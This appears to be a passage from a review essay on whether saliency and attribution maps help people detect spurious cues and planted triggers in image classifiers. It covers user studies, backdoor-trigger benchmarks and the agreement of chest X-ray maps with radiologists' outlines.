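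The researchers checked whether the models relied on the cues by adding each cue to images without it. They counted a model as flawed if adding the cue switched its prediction to the cue's class more than 85% of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time for every cue and class.

They then drew maps for images that contained the tag and compared them with a mask that marked only the tag. The table shows the average SSIM:

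| Task | Gradient, flawed model | Gradient, sound model | Integrated gradients, flawed model | Integrated gradients, sound model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Knee arthritis | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Dog breeds | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

The flawed and sound models' maps mark the tag to a similar degree. On dog breeds, the sound model's gradient maps matched the mask slightly better than the flawed model's. Someone who sees the tag highlighted therefore can't conclude that the model relies on it. Shah and colleagues found the same problem in BlockMNIST, where gradients highlighted a patch that the networks did not need.

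The blurred background was harder to detect. Even when the model relied on it, the maps scored only 0.13 to 0.35 against the correct mask, depending on the method and task.

A practitioner who does not suspect a cue may look only at images without it, so Adebayo and colleagues also compared the flawed and sound models' maps for such images. For the tag in the bone-age task, the similarity was 0.75 with guided backpropagation and 0.35 to 0.39 with the other three methods. They conclude that the maps do not reveal the flaw. This is convincing for guided backpropagation, but by their rule of thumb a score below 0.4 means weak similarity, so the other methods' maps did differ. Two sound networks trained from different random weights would also produce somewhat different maps, and comparing them would show how much of the difference comes from the flaw. A practitioner with only one model, however,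 cannot make such comparisons.

In the user study, 200 people rated dog-breed models on the same five-point scale. About half of them had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told one randomly chosen group about possible spurious cues and told the other group nothing. Besides SmoothGrad maps, they tested TCAV, which measures how strongly a class score depends on a concept that the user supplies, and a method that ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. These are the median ratings:

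| What participants saw | Sound model, not told | Flawed model, not told | Sound model, told | Flawed model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Among participants who knew nothing about the cues, those who saw maps gave the flawed model a median rating of 3, while those who saw only predictions gave it 4. The maps seem to have made people more doubtful, but 3 is the middle of the scale, and Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation led uninformed participants to reject the flawed model. Telling participants about the cues did not lower the median among those who saw maps. Only informed participants who saw TCAV scores rejected the model.

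Adebayo and colleagues advise practitioners to use maps to confirm a visible cue that they already suspect. This requires images that contain the cue and maps for the class associated with it. But someone who suspects a hospital tag can paste it into other images and count how often the prediction changes, as the researchers did to define the flaw. This test is more direct and doesn't need a map. Maps would be most valuable for cues that nobody suspects. In this study, they made people doubt the flawed model but not reject it.

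*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic and argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues. It proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on this task. Such a score can show that an explanation contains information about the cue, but only a test with users can show whether people would notice it.

### Benchmarks with planted cues

Other researchers test maps without users, by checking whether a map points to a cue that the model is known to use. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested 16 attribution methods on two image classifiers with planted triggers. For example, a smiley-face patch made one classifier label almost any photograph a bullfrog. The researchers put such patches into 100 photographs and measured how well each map correlated with a mask of the patch,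 using an edge detector as a control.

Only occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time and records how the output changes, consistently beat the edge detector. The gradient, LIME and three other methods did slightly better than the edge detector on average. Integrated gradients and gradient times input did not, possibly in part because they give both positive and negative scores, and negative scores inside the patch lower the correlation with the mask.

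The test is easy in that the user already has images that contain the trigger. Casper and colleagues add that models tend to learn planted triggers especially strongly, so real flaws may be harder to find. But the test may also be too strict. If the network recognises the smiley face by its eyes, a map that highlights only the eyes is correct but correlates poorly with a mask of the whole patch.

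In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) use a measure that largely avoids this problem. They take an image with a trigger, replace the highest-scoring pixels with the matching pixels from the original image and run the same network again. If the map has found the pixels the network uses, the planted error should disappear. The repaired image has no blank areas and the network needs no retraining, which avoids two common objections to removing pixels. They also measure recall, the share of the trigger the map finds. If a trigger has 100 pixels and 60 of them are among the map's top 100, recall is 60%.

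In a comparison of nine methods on three sets of images, gradient methods and methods that average gradients along a path ("path methods") generally did better than Grad-CAM and FullGrad. Gradient methods did best on CIFAR-10 and path methods did best on traffic signs, with path methods more consistent overall. Making the trigger more visible did not help the maps locate it.

The results also depended on each method's settings. Gradients worked better with absolute values, and both gradient and path methods located the trigger better when they explained the logit instead of the probability. Yang and colleagues chose the settings for each group of methods by testing them on the same benchmark. This probably makes the final results look better than they would in practice, because someone looking for an unknown flaw has no known trigger to test the settings on.

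Planted cues can also help with choosing a method. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) ran its own faithfulness tests on a model with a planted cue. A version of integrated gradients that squares scores and averages them over noisy copies of the image did better than the ordinary version. The paper describes this version as the most promising for helping users find the cue, but only a user study can confirm that.

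### Agreement with radiologists

Researchers seldom know which features a medical imaging model uses, so in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) compared maps with radiologists' outlines of disease. They tested seven methods, including Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion, on ten conditions. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and a separate group of radiologists drew their own to measure how well experts agree.

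The first measure was overlap, the area that two outlines share divided by the total area they cover. If two outlines each enclose 100 pixels and 50 of those are shared, they cover 150 in total and the overlap is 0.33. The second was the hit rate, how often the map's highest-scoring point lies inside the reference outline.

Grad-CAM with the DenseNet121 network generally did best. In the July 2022 version of the preprint, its average overlap was 26.6% worse than the radiologists' and its hit rate was 29.4% worse. Small lung lesions, conditions that appeared in several places and conditions with complex shapes were especially difficult. On lung lesions, its overlap was 76.2% worse. But its overlap was significantly better than the radiologists' for two conditions, atelectasis (a collapsed part of the lung) and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material).

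The Harvard Medical School news article *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* reported that tools with such maps were worse than radiologists at spotting lesions. But a saliency map is meant to show what the network relied on, which may not be the lesion. If a network relies on a hospital tag, a faithful map highlights the tag and scores zero for finding the lesion, while a map that highlights the lung looks better but hides the flaw.

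The network recognised support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, very well, with an AUC of 0.969, but the highest-scoring point of the map lay on the device in only 35.7% of cases. Either the map missed the device that the network was using, or the network was using something else. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the model or the saliency method is responsible for poor localisation. The study is good evidence against using these maps to outline disease, but it does not measure how faithful they are to the model.

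Researchers have applied the same measure to *MedicalPatchNet*, a network that is meant to explain itself. It classifies X-rays using image patches and nearly matches an ordinary network on the ten conditions, with an average AUC of 0.907 against 0.908. When a map is part of the model's own calculation, a miss is more likely to come from the model than from the map, but a hit still does not show which feature inside the outline the model used.

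### What people learn from maps

A person who understands a model should be able to predict what it will do. Alqaraawi and colleagues tested this in 2020 with maps from layer-wise relevance propagation. According to Adebayo and colleagues' 2020 paper, the maps improved participants' understanding of an image classifier but were of limited use for predicting its output on new images. The same paper cites two other 2020 studies as grounds for doubt. Shen and Huang studied whether explanations help people identify a model's wrong labels, and Eric Chu, Deb Roy and Jacob Andreas studied whether explanations help people make better predictions together with a model.

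It is useful to compare maps with other aids, as well as with showing people only predictions. According to Adebayo and colleagues' 2022 paper, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen found in a large 2021 study that attribution maps were no more effective than showing people the most similar training images. So even if maps help people, simpler information about the data might help them just as much.

Medical research has often not tested how explanations affect the people who use them. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography* reviewed 14 studies of explanation methods, five of which used saliency maps or other attribution methods. Of the 14 studies, five judged only whether the explanations looked plausible, seven measured the explanations' quality on their own data, and two tested them on other data. None measured whether explanations changed how radiologists worked or how well they read the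 images. There is therefore little evidence on whether saliency maps help or mislead radiologists reading mammograms.

### Flaws that maps have exposed

Researchers have used attribution methods to expose flaws in classifiers. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained an image classifier on photographs with snow behind the wolves, then used LIME to show that it recognised wolves by the snow. Others found flaws that nobody had planted. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues used explanations to expose "Clever Hans" classifiers, which reach the right answer through the wrong clue. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee found that networks for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays relied on shortcuts. Adebayo and colleagues accept these successes but suggest that they often involved cues researchers already suspected.

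Explanations of hidden units in B-cos networks also showed that some units responded mainly to watermarks, and the maps of one B-cos network highlighted the edges of every image. The edges were easy to notice because they appeared on every map, but a hospital tag that occurs in just one class is visible only to someone who happens to look at images that contain it.

Some cues are hard to show on a map. In another study that Adebayo and colleagues cite, a network for detecting hip fractures relied on the type of scanner. A scanner may leave a mark in one corner, which a map could highlight, but it may also change the contrast or noise of the whole image. If the network relied on a change like that, the map would have no obvious place to highlight, and viewers might see highlighted bone and conclude that the network was using the bone.

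These successes show that maps can expose a wrong reason, but not how often they fail to. When a flawed model's map looks normal, nobody notices the flaw, so the failure goes unreported. Measuring how often this happens requires experiments in which researchers plant the flaws themselves.

### Maps from networks that are linear for each input

Neither user study by Adebayo and colleagues included gated linear networks or B-cos networks. The appearance of the digit maps and the localisation scores of B-cos networks do not show whether people with these maps would catch a flawed model they would otherwise have approved.

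The gradient maps in the 2020 user study come closest to such a test. If the dog classifier had ReLU gates, as image classifiers of this kind usually do, these maps showed the size of its effective weights. In that case, it is mildly encouraging that the model that relied on the background got a median rating of 2 and the sound one got 4. A study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues is less encouraging. They gave people a linear model of house prices, and Adebayo and colleagues report that participants found it hard to identify the model's mistakes even with its coefficients. These coefficients are exact and apply to every input, so exact weights alone do not seem to be enough for people to find a model's mistakes.

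A proper test would be easy to run with the digit classifier. Researchers could add a small mark to every training image of a 3 and train some networks on these images and others on unmarked ones. Before showing anyone the maps, they would have to add the mark to other digits to check which networks relied on it. Participants who knew nothing about the mark would then decide which networks to approve.

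One group should see only predictions, and another should see predictions and the average training image of each digit. The average image of a 3 would contain the mark too, and anyone can compute it without a network. The maps would therefore have to help people more than the average image does, for instance by helping them distinguish networks that rely on the mark from networks that were trained on images containing it but do not rely on it. Researchers could train the second kind by adding the mark equally often to every digit.
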